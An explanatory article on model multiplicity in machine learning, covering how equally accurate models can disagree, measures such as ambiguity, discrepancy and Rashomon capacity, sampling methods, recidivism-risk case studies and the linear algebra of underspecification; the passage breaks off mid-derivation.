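# Model multiplicity in overparameterised models: why one dataset and training procedure can yield many distinct predictors

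## What does it mean for equally accurate models to disagree?

Model multiplicity is the existence of several machine-learning models that are equally accurate on a task but differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. Suppose a bank has two models that predict whether loan applicants will repay, and it tests both on 100 past applicants whose outcomes it knows. Each model is right about 90 of them. If both are wrong about the same ten people, they agree on everyone. But if they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 20 people, because with only two possible predictions, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Accuracy is 90% in both cases because it measures how many mistakes a model makes, not which applicants it gets wrong. A bank that chooses by accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer either model, even though the choice may decide the outcome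 for 20 people.

The training data for such a model are past cases with known outcomes, here old applications and whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which in a neural network are mostly "weights". Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a score for how badly the predictions miss the known outcomes. A model can do well on cases it has effectively memorised, so developers keep some cases out of training and measure the error on those, called the held-out error. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure, from starting weights to finished model. Parts of a run are random, such as the starting weights and the order of the training cases, and a number called the random seed fixes these choices. With a new seed, the same code and data will usually produce a different network.

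A model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Modern neural networks generally are, so many settings of their weights fit equally well. But overparameterisation is only one of several causes of multiplicity, and very small models show the effect too. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2020) construct an example with 100 data points and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff. Each point has two yes-or-no features, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one is present. There are 25 points for each of the four combinations, and no linear classifier can get more than 75 points right. Four different classifiers reach 75, each failing on a different combination, so any two disagree on 50 points. These classifiers have three parameters,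 and collecting more data in the same proportions would leave them tied. Marx and colleagues also found conflicting predictions among linear models with about 20 features, fitted to the real records of thousands of criminal defendants.

### Different weights, different functions, different predictions

Two training runs almost never end with the same weights, but the resulting models disagree only if their outputs differ for some input. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters but not the output for any input. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. If a unit outputs zero when its total is negative and the total itself otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and any bias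 while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many transformations of this kind.

Two models can also compute different functions that agree on all the available data. Zhao and colleagues describe weight changes that preserve a network's outputs on a given batch of data but not necessarily on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic with a standard textbook model that has only two parameters, the transmission rate, β, and the number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten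 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, as does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days, so both settings fit the early data equally well. Their later forecasts differ, and D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart. Which fit an analyst gets depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

The two loan models at the beginning differ more visibly, since their predictions conflict on cases the bank already has in hand.

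*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) names these differences. Procedural multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models reach their predictions in different ways, whether or not the predictions differ. The paper's technical criterion is a difference in the decision surface, the boundary between the inputs a model puts in one class and those it puts in another, so reshuffled copies of the same model do not qualify. In one example, taken from earlier work, two credit-scoring models make the same prediction on every data point, but the explanation of one model's decision rests on gender and that of the other on income and tax payments. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same input. It is a special case of procedural multiplicity, because models that give different predictions must have different decision surfaces.

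Whether two models count as disagreeing depends on which data someone has checked. Any two models with different decision surfaces will disagree on some conceivable input, as Black and colleagues point out, but nobody observes the disagreement if the data contain no such input. Marx and colleagues define predictive multiplicity on the training data alone, while Black and colleagues include test data. Two models that agree on every case checked so far may therefore still disagree about the next applicant.

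The terminology is still changing. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses "decision-basis multiplicity" for the narrower case where models make the same prediction for an input but base it on different features.

### From explaining nature to predicting people

The statistician Leo Breiman popularised the idea in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) as the "Rashomon effect", which occurs when many different equations in a class have about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same violent incident. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three examples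 of what such equations might look like. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears more than once, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. An analyst would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter.

Breiman had seen the same thing in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

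Statisticians commonly fitted a single model, checked that it fitted acceptably and then read its coefficients as facts about the world. Breiman objected that such conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". In one of his examples, analysts studying faculty salaries at a university ran a regression on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. They found a statistically significant coefficient for gender, which was accepted as strong evidence of sex discrimination. With that many variables, other equations may well fit about as closely, and gender might not have the same weight in all of them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates the argument in general terms: if many different models are equally good, the analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data.

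Breiman worried much less about the predictions themselves. He advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. That is reasonable for forecasting ozone levels, one of his early projects, because forecasters mostly care how often their warnings are wrong, but it is harder to accept when each prediction concerns a particular person.

Marx and colleagues observed that many models are now used only for prediction, in areas such as lending and criminal justice, so good models can conflict over decisions as well as explanations. One model may predict that a defendant will commit another crime while a second model, which performs equally well, predicts the opposite. In that situation, they suggest, one might disregard the prediction for that defendant or not deploy a model at all. Similarly, a bank can use its model to explain why it refused a loan, but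 an equally good model would have supported approval, with its own explanation.

When models disagree about a case with two possible outcomes, one of the predictions will turn out to be right, but nobody knows which at the time of the decision, and the models' overall accuracy doesn't show which. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, which concerns whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, from accuracy, which concerns whether the prediction is right. All the good models may therefore agree about a patient and still be wrong, which suggests that they share a bias.

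### The set of good models

To study any of this one has to say which models count as equally good. The usual device is the Rashomon set, all models of a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best or baseline model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it relative to a reference model f_ref, which might be a rule already in use in a hospital. For a class of models F, a loss L and a tolerance ε, the set is

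R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε }.

If the baseline loan model errs on 10% of applicants and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 11%. The expected loss is an average over the whole population, which nobody can observe, so Fisher and colleagues also define an empirical version of the set that uses the loss on the data at hand. Marx and colleagues use a version of this empirical set, which they call the level set, defined by the error rate on the training data.

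Membership in the set depends on the analyst's choice of tolerance and model class. Widening the tolerance can only add models, and a richer class, such as neural networks instead of linear equations, brings in candidates that the narrower class did not contain. Models can conflict even at a tolerance of zero, as the 100-point example above shows. Marx and colleagues usually allow a small tolerance above zero, because a model with slightly higher training error may perform better in deployment.

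Nobody can list every neural network that performs nearly as well as the best one. Researchers instead train a pool of networks and keep the near-best ones. These are only a sample, so even if they agree, other networks in the full set may not. The number of near-best networks is also a poor guide to how much they disagree. When Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than varying the order of the data, but more disagreement among them.

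Underspecification is a closely related idea, but it describes a training pipeline. D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the type of model, the training data, the procedure that fits the model to the data, and a final check on held-out cases from the same population. The pipeline is underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. A Rashomon set may contain odd models that no ordinary training run would find, whereas underspecification concerns the models a developer could end up with.

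D'Amour and colleagues focus mainly on how those models perform outside the population they were trained on, and one of their examples again uses linear models. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and because neighbouring variants tend to occur together, researchers commonly pick one representative from each cluster. The team built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, choosing different representatives each time. On held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, the scores performed about equally well. On participants classed as "non-British", their performance varied far more. A score's rank in the British group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the British data gave the developer almost no help in finding the scores that would also do well in the other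 group.

### Uncertainty, variance and multiplicity

Statisticians could describe unreliable predictions long before anyone spoke of multiplicity, so it is fair to ask whether the new term adds anything. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, addresses this question.

Ganesh and colleagues compare multiplicity with prediction uncertainty, using a standard definition of uncertainty. This definition averages the predicted probabilities for one applicant across all models of a given kind, weighting each model by how probable it is given the data. The uncertainty is the entropy of that average, which is zero when the answer is certain and highest when repayment and default are equally likely. Ganesh and colleagues define multiplicity by the same formula, but average only over the Rashomon set. A poorly fitting model can contribute to uncertainty but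 not to multiplicity, because nobody would deploy it.

The restriction is useful, but the formula does not isolate disagreement. Suppose that exactly half of all applicants with a certain record repay, and every good model gives such an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. The models agree completely, yet the entropy is at its maximum even within the Rashomon set, because the outcome itself is so uncertain. The review's practical advice fits this case better than its equation does: when the problem is noise in the world, uncertainty is the right concept, and comparing good models adds little. Multiplicity is useful when someone wants to know how a choice made during development changed the result.

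In statistics, variance measures how much a model's prediction would change if one collected a new dataset and trained again. Multiplicity, as Ganesh and colleagues formulate it, concerns differences among the models in the Rashomon set for a fixed dataset. Ordinary linear regression shows how the two can differ. It normally has a single best solution for each dataset, so rerunning it on the same data changes nothing and all its variance comes from the data. Many other equations may still fit that dataset nearly as well.

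Different choices in the pipeline can lead a developer to different good models, and Ganesh and colleagues sort these choices by how deliberate they are. Adding a penalty to make a model fairer is intentional. Adopting a popular network design without checking that it suits the task is conventional. Picking a random seed is arbitrary, since no one can tell in advance how a given seed will affect the finished model. Most real choices are a mixture of these types.

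The equations separate multiplicity from variance more clearly than papers do in practice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) distinguishes multiplicity within the Rashomon set from the arbitrariness that comes from changes in the training data or the learning procedure. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) includes changes to the data as "dataset multiplicity", alongside a "parametric" kind that comes from changes to the model. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) applies the term to models trained on the same dataset, but studies agreement between models trained on independent samples. The disagreement rate between models trained with two seeds on one dataset is a different quantity from the rate between models trained on two fresh datasets, and papers may report either as multiplicity.

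## How is the disagreement measured, and how large is it?

Marx and colleagues measure predictive multiplicity by counting the people whose predictions change when another good model from the Rashomon set replaces the baseline, normally the model a developer would deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction differs from the baseline's under at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions differ from the baseline's under any single model in the set.

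Call the baseline h₀, and let dᵢ(h) equal 1 if model h gives person i a different prediction from h₀, and 0 if it gives the same one. For n people, with h ranging over the Rashomon set,

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₕ dᵢ(h)

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σᵢ dᵢ(h)

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. In ambiguity the maximum is inside the sum, so a different model may produce each person's change. Discrepancy requires a single model to produce all the changes, so it can never exceed ambiguity.

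Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. In the 100-point example from the previous section, any two of the four best linear classifiers disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50% whichever one is the baseline. If the baseline is the classifier that misclassifies the points with both features, ambiguity is 100%, because the prediction for every point changes under at least one of the other three classifiers. Predictions for the points with both features change under all three, and predictions for each remaining group change under the classifier that misclassifies that group.

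Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on discrepancy, which follows from counting mistakes. As with the two loan models, exactly one model is wrong wherever two of them differ. The number of cases on which they differ therefore cannot exceed the baseline's mistakes plus the competitor's. If the baseline's error rate is R and the tolerance is ε, the competitor's error rate is at most R + ε, and so

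discrepancy ≤ R + (R + ε) = 2R + ε.

The 100-point example reaches this limit, with an error rate of 25%, a tolerance of zero and a discrepancy of 50%. If a loan model errs on 10% of applicants and the tolerance is one percentage point, no single competitor can change more than 21% of the predictions. The limit is higher for a less accurate baseline, so Marx and colleagues recommend measuring multiplicity around the best model available. This limit does not apply to ambiguity, because different competitors can change the predictions of different people.

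### Searching every linear model

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues can compute both measures exactly using integer programming, which finds the best solution to a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each person has one such unknown, which is either 0 or 1.

To compute discrepancy, the solver uses each switch to record whether a candidate classifier agrees with the baseline about that person. It then searches for the coefficients that minimise the number of agreements while keeping the error rate within the tolerance.

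Computing ambiguity takes one search per person. The solver finds the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. If this classifier's error is within the tolerance, the person counts towards ambiguity, because a good model would have treated them differently. Otherwise, no good linear model would have changed the prediction. Each search yields an error rate, so an analyst can work out the ambiguity for every tolerance without choosing one in advance. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower limits on its answer, which give limits on the two measures.

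Marx and colleagues applied the method to eight datasets of about 5,400 to 115,000 records each, drawn from three American studies of criminal defendants and prisoners. The predicted outcomes included rearrest and failure to appear in court. Even the best linear classifiers, found by directly minimising training errors, were wrong about 31% to 38% of the training cases. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets.

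One of the datasets comes from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. For rearrest on any charge, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. This discrepancy is far below the 66% limit for a baseline error of 32.7%, so the most different good model still shared most of the baseline's mistakes. On the test data, which the models had not seen, the most different model disagreed with the baseline on about 15% of cases, and its error rate was 34.5% against the baseline's 33.4%. The test set contained only about 1,100 people, so a difference in error that small could easily be chance, and a developer would have had little reason to call either model better.

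Some predictions can be reversed without noticeably raising the error rate. For one person whom the baseline model predicted would be rearrested, the search found a classifier that predicted the opposite, had the same training and test error to a tenth of a percentage point, and changed well under 1% of the other predictions.

Disagreement also affected racial groups unequally. In the COMPAS data on violent offences, 72.9% of African-American defendants received conflicting predictions from models within one percentage point of the best, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. For these defendants, the prediction depends on which model is chosen, and switching models could help or harm them.

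Few developers run a specialised search like this, so Marx and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary practice. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS rearrest data, varying only the regularisation, a penalty that discourages large coefficients. In this pool, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%, compared with 44% and 17% in the full search. The comparison is slightly uneven because the pool had its own baseline, chosen by cross-validation, but the pool's figures are lower mainly because varying the penalty produces only a small part of the range of good linear classifiers. A pool of models can therefore show that multiplicity exists, but low disagreement within the pool is only weak evidence that multiplicity is low.

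### When the model gives a probability

Many models output a risk, such as a 30% chance of default, and someone else chooses the cutoff for a yes-or-no decision. Counting the yes-or-no predictions that differ between models can then overstate or understate how much their risk estimates disagree.

Ambiguity and discrepancy can miss large conflicts because they only compare yes-or-no predictions. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) illustrate this in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* with 400 cases and two models that perform almost equally well. The models make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case, so both measures are zero. Yet for one case, one model predicts a 9.3% risk and the other predicts 40.0%. A doctor or a lender might well act differently on those two numbers.

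Their remedy is the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the Rashomon set assigns to a person:

V(x) = from min g(x) to max g(x), over all models g in the set.

To find the upper end of one patient's range of predicted risks, an analyst can refit the model as well as possible while requiring it to give that patient a risk of at least 20%, then check whether its performance is still within the tolerance. The analyst repeats this with 30%, 40% and so on until performance falls outside the tolerance. This works well for logistic regression because its loss is convex, so a solver can reliably find the minimum. The two ends of the range may come from different models, and there may be values between them that no model within the tolerance predicts.

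Watson-Daniels and colleagues also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to predicted risks. The analyst first chooses the smallest change that matters, say 20 percentage points. Ambiguity is the share of people whose predicted risk changes by at least that much under at least one good model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predicted risk changes by at least that much when a single good model replaces the original. The threshold depends on the use, since a shift of five points may matter for a treatment decision but not for a marketing campaign.

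The yes-or-no count can also exaggerate disagreement. Hsu and Calmon (2022) consider two models that give a person a 49% and a 51% chance of the same outcome. The models hardly differ, but a 50% cutoff makes their predictions conflict. *Rashomon Capacity* recommends reporting multiplicity for both scores and decisions, and proposes a measure that works for either.

Their measure, Rashomon capacity, describes how widely the good models' probabilities for one person are spread. It treats each model's output as a probability distribution over the possible classes. The distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, a standard quantity from information theory. The calculation gives each model h a weight P(h), finds the central distribution q that is closest to the weighted outputs on average, and then chooses the weights that make this average distance as large as possible:

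C(x) = max over P, min over q, of Σₕ P(h) × KL(h(x) ‖ q)

Rashomon capacity = 2^C(x), with C(x) in bits.

The capacity lies between 1 and the number of classes. It is 1 when all the good models give identical probabilities. With two classes, it is 2 only if one good model gives the first class a probability of 100% and another gives the second class a probability of 100%. Capacity depends much more on how far apart the models' outputs are than on how many models there are. In one of Hsu and Calmon's examples, three models give a person a 45%, 50% and 60% chance of being in the first class, and the capacity is about 1.01. In another, two models give chances of 85% and 10%, and the capacity is about 1.37.

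Capacity can make a large disagreement look small, as Hsu and Calmon acknowledge. The second value is only 1.37 on a scale from 1 to 2, even though the predicted probability moves from 10% to 85%. The viable prediction range is easier to read when there are only two outcomes, but capacity is more useful with many classes, where a single range cannot describe how the probabilities shift among them.

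### Sampling what cannot be searched

Exact computation does not work for neural networks of ordinary size. A linear classifier for the COMPAS data has about 20 coefficients, while a network may have millions of weights. The network's loss also has many separate valleys, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of weights. A solver would have to rule out every valley to show that no good network would change a particular person's prediction.

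The usual pool of near-best networks gives a lower limit on ambiguity, discrepancy, the viable prediction range and Rashomon capacity, provided all its members meet the tolerance. This is because adding a model to the set never reduces these measures. Ganesh and colleagues classify measures by this property in their review. The property also lets researchers compare sampling methods, since the method that finds more disagreement at the same tolerance has come closer to the true value.

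The tolerance needs some justification. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing it on the uncertainty in the measured loss, which an analyst can estimate by repeatedly resampling the data. With n test cases, this uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many test cases would justify a tolerance about half as wide.

The most common way to collect good networks is retraining. A developer runs the same procedure with many random seeds and discards any network whose loss is too high. Ordinary training produces the remaining networks, which matters when asking what might have been deployed. But training is not designed to find disagreement, so a hundred runs may all miss a network that would have treated a certain person differently. Each attempt also requires a full training run. The variety of the networks matters more than their number. On the COMPAS data, Hsu and Calmon could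 reproduce the spread of capacities in a pool of 163 networks with ten of them, picked one by one for the variation they added.

Hsu and Calmon instead search for disagreement directly, by perturbing the weights of a trained network. For each person and each class, their algorithm changes the weights in small steps that raise the network's score for that class, and stops when the overall loss reaches the tolerance. This produces one network per class for each person, with the highest score for that class that the algorithm could find. A mathematical result supports using so few networks. However large the Rashomon set, one person's capacity depends on at most as many models as there are classes, so two are enough for a yes-or-no question.

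In their experiments on income, recidivism, education and image data, this method found higher capacities than 100 retrained networks did. It still gives only a lower limit, because small steps from one starting network may never reach a better solution in another low-loss region. It can also overstate the disagreement that ordinary training would produce, because a network whose weights were adjusted to change one applicant's result can meet the tolerance even though ordinary training might never produce it. The search also has to be repeated for every person and class, which takes a lot of computation on large datasets.

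Dropout can generate different models with less computation. Developers have long used it during training, where it switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it after training instead. Each random selection of units yields a slightly different network, and the method adds those whose loss stays within the tolerance to the sample. A variant multiplies the weights by random numbers close to 1.

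The dropout rate controls how far the loss is likely to rise. For linear regression the relation is exact. If each coefficient wⱼ has a probability p of being set to zero, the expected increase in squared error is

p(1 − p) × Σⱼ wⱼ² sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the sum of the squared values of feature j, and the comparison is with the original model after multiplying all its coefficients by 1 − p. Raising the dropout rate from 1% to 20% makes the expected increase about 16 times larger. For networks with several layers, Hsu, Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the increase that holds with high probability.

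They compared all three methods on six financial and medical datasets, using networks with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units. Per model, dropout was about 30 to 300 times faster than retraining and, where they also timed weight perturbation, 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than that. Weight perturbation found the most disagreement. Dropout mostly found more than retraining at the same tolerance, and on two of the datasets it found many conflicting predictions while retraining gave an ambiguity close to zero.

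That ranking may not hold for larger networks. Dropout produces variations on one trained model, so it finds only models close to that one. Hsu, Li and colleagues report that it can find less disagreement than retraining when the space of possible networks is extremely large, because retraining reaches distant solutions that dropout cannot. They suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each resulting model. Dropout also requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor of a commercial model may not have.

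For sparse decision trees, an analyst can compute any of the measures exactly, because every tree in the Rashomon set can be listed. A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of questions about a case, such as whether the defendant is under 25, and a sparse tree uses only a few questions. According to Hsu, Li and colleagues, Xin and colleagues (2022) proved that large parts of the space of such trees contain no good models, so their algorithm can skip those parts and still list and store the whole set. With the complete list, an analyst can also establish whether any good tree would have changed a person's prediction. The list covers only sparse trees, so a good neural network might still give that person a different prediction.

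### What is likely, as opposed to possible

A person counts towards ambiguity if even one good model disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity can be very high when many models are sampled. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) used dropout to create sets of 5,000 variants of a network that they had trained to imitate another one. On one task, predicting from American census data whether people had stayed in the same home over the past year, ambiguity ranged from 40% to 100% at low dropout rates, while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Each variant changed hardly any predictions, but different variants changed different ones, so the 5,000 together changed many.

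Someone who wants to know how often good models disagree needs an average. Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two independently trained models give different predictions. For a single person, self-consistency is the probability that two such models agree, so it equals one minus the pairwise disagreement. If a share p of the models predicts that a defendant will reoffend, then

pairwise disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

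self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Ambiguity counts a defendant on whom the models are evenly split the same as one on whom only 1% of them dissent. Two randomly chosen models disagree about the first defendant half the time, which is the maximum with two possible predictions, and about the second roughly 2% of the time.

Average measures of disagreement depend on how the models were produced. In work on fairness in classification, Cooper and colleagues introduced self-consistency for models trained on different samples of the data. Unlike ambiguity, self-consistency can rise or fall as models are added, so its value for a few models is not a guaranteed lower limit on its value for a larger set.

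*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Singh and Castillo, shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. It examines RisCanvi, a tool that has helped Catalan prison staff assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019 to build replacement models, scoring systems that add up points for 43 features and compare the total with a cutoff. They collected 78 systems with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

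The 78 systems assigned their points quite differently, so procedural multiplicity was high. When Singh and Castillo tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. The other 30% or so received at least one conflicting prediction. But two systems picked at random disagreed about a randomly chosen person only 9% of the time, less than a third of the share who received conflicting predictions.

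The share of people with contested predictions (30%) can be much higher than the share of model pairs that disagree about any one person, because one differing model is enough to make a prediction contested. For example, if 77 of 78 models predict that a person will not reoffend and one predicts that the person will, only 77 of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree, or 2.6%.

Singh and Castillo also work out how bad the average could be. Suppose a pool has K models, and r of them are wrong about a certain person. The other K − r are right, and since there are only two possible predictions, r(K − r) pairs disagree. For a given average error rate, the total number of disagreeing pairs is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the people. Let L be the average error rate, let μ = KL be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and let δ be the fractional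 part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

For two models that are each wrong less than half the time, this reduces to a maximum disagreement of 2L, the same limit Marx and colleagues found for a tolerance of zero. The maximum is lower for larger pools, because when there are many models, some of their mistakes must fall on the same people. With an error rate of 10%, two models can disagree on up to 20% of people, but the average pair in a very large pool can disagree on at most 18%. The four classifiers in the 100-point example have evenly spread mistakes and also reach the maximum for their number and error rate, with the average pair disagreeing on 50% of the points.

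Real models rarely disagree as much as the formula allows. The scoring systems that Singh and Castillo fitted before searching for fairer ones misclassified 35% of the people in the test set. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula guarantees a self-consistency of only 54%, but Singh and Castillo observed 91% in their pool. The models mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

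The average disagreement of 9% comes entirely from the contested 30% of people, among whom two randomly chosen systems disagree roughly 30% of the time. The overall agreement rate of 91% therefore overstates agreement for people in that group, which is only about 70%.

The appropriate measure depends on who is asking. For a prisoner who wants to contest an assessment, the relevant measure may be ambiguity, which is based on whether any equally good model would have given a different result, such as a lower risk. For a prison service that wants to know how many assessments would probably change if it had picked another model from the pool, it is pairwise disagreement. Discrepancy measures how many could change in the worst case.

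The Catalan figures do not show that the earlier American ones were exaggerated. Marx and colleagues searched every linear classifier within the tolerance, while Singh and Castillo sampled 78 systems that also had to meet fairness conditions and ensure that progress in rehabilitation never raised a person's risk score. These extra requirements may have excluded some models that would have disagreed. Singh and Castillo describe the self-consistency they measured as a property of how they trained the models. They note that one would have to search person by person, as Marx and colleagues did, to establish whether some other acceptable system would change a given prisoner's prediction.

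## Why do the training data leave a large model undetermined?

The linear classifiers and scoring systems in the previous section had far fewer parameters than training cases. None of them could get every case right, so they could conflict by making different mistakes. An overparameterised model can fit every training case exactly, usually in infinitely many ways, and randomness in training helps determine which fit it reaches.

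A model with two weights and one training case shows how training data can leave a model undetermined. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training case has input (1, 1) and target 1. Any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits this case perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1.5, −0.5).

Developers usually train such models by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², each step adds the same amount to both weights, because both inputs equal 1. This moves their sum towards 1 but leaves their difference unchanged. From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (1, −1), with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (1.1, −0.9), then to (1.18, −0.82), and settle at (1.5, −0.5), where their difference is still 2.

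Both models now predict 1 for the training case. For the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 0.5 and the second 1.5. If the true value is 1, each prediction is off by 0.5, so a test on this case gives no reason to prefer either model, even though one prediction is three times the other.

More data narrow the choice of model only if they rule out some of the models that fit the existing data. A second training case with the input (2, 2) and the target 2 rules out none, because every model that fits the first case also fits this one. A second case with the input (1, 0) and the target 1 would leave only the model with weights (1, 0).

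### What gradient descent leaves unchanged

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, with one column per weight, and let y be the vector of targets. The model's predictions are Xw, and the squared loss ½‖Xw − y‖² has the gradient Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights along a weighted sum of the inputs, and leaves unchanged any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of them. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this part as the component that the data do not "see".

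Suppose there are more weights than training cases and no training input is a combination of the others. With small enough steps, gradient descent from the starting weights w₀ converges to

w = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w₀, where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which converts the targets into weights that fit them. The first term, X⁺y, depends only on the data. In the second term, X⁺X extracts the part of w₀ that lies in the directions spanned by the training inputs. Multiplying w₀ by I − X⁺X, where I is the identity matrix, removes that part and leaves the part that has no effect on any training prediction. In the two-weight example, X⁺y is (0.5, 0.5). The starting weights (1, −1) are perpendicular to the only training input, so the second term is all of (1, −1), and the sum is (1.5, −0.5).

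If training starts from zero, the second term vanishes and gradient descent reaches X⁺y, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves. This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Every other exact fit is X⁺y plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is longer. For example, the sum of squares is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 2.5 for (1.5, −0.5).

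*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) describes how gradient descent from any other starting point ends at the exact fit closest to where it began. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) derives the same result for stochastic gradient descent, which uses only part of the data for each update. In this linear setting, the order of the training cases therefore has no effect on the final weights. But *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows that varying the starting weights can produce every linear model that fits the data exactly.

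The formula also gives the size of the disagreement. For a new input x, two runs that start from w₀ and w₀′ differ in their predictions by

xᵀ(I − X⁺X)(w₀ − w₀′).

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear model from two different starting points, and both runs fit the training data exactly. The two resulting models make the same prediction for any input that is a linear combination of the training inputs. For other inputs, the difference between their predictions depends on the starting points, which have nothing to do with the task. With 1,000 training cases and a million weights, the data leave at least 999,000 independent directions in weight space unconstrained.

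Starting every run from zero would make all linear models reach the same minimum-norm solution, but that solution is not necessarily the best one. If the true weights in the small example are (1, 0), the minimum-norm solution (0.5, 0.5) is as far from them as (1.5, −0.5) is. This remedy does not work for neural networks, because if all the units in a layer start with the same weights, gradient descent normally gives them the same updates and they stay identical. Developers therefore give the units random starting weights.

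### Equal error from unrelated mistakes

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network in which this randomness has a large effect. Their random-feature model has one hidden layer and computes

f(x) = v · σ(Wx).

The matrix W holds the weights of the hidden layer, which are drawn at random. The function σ acts on each hidden unit separately, for example by replacing negative totals with zero. Only the output weights v are trained. When there are at least as many hidden units as training cases, v is the minimum-norm exact fit, so its starting point no longer matters and, for a given dataset, all the remaining randomness comes from W.

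This analysis uses artificial data in which the correct answer is a fixed linear function of the input. D'Amour and colleagues let the number of inputs, hidden units and training cases grow in fixed proportion. In that limit, the formula for a network's error on new cases from the same source does not contain W, so almost every random draw of W gives the same error. Ordinary testing therefore cannot distinguish the resulting networks.

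Their mistakes are another matter. Let h₁ and h₂ be the errors of two such networks on the same input, and let M be the mean squared error they share. Then

average of (h₁ − h₂)² = 2M − 2 × average of h₁h₂.

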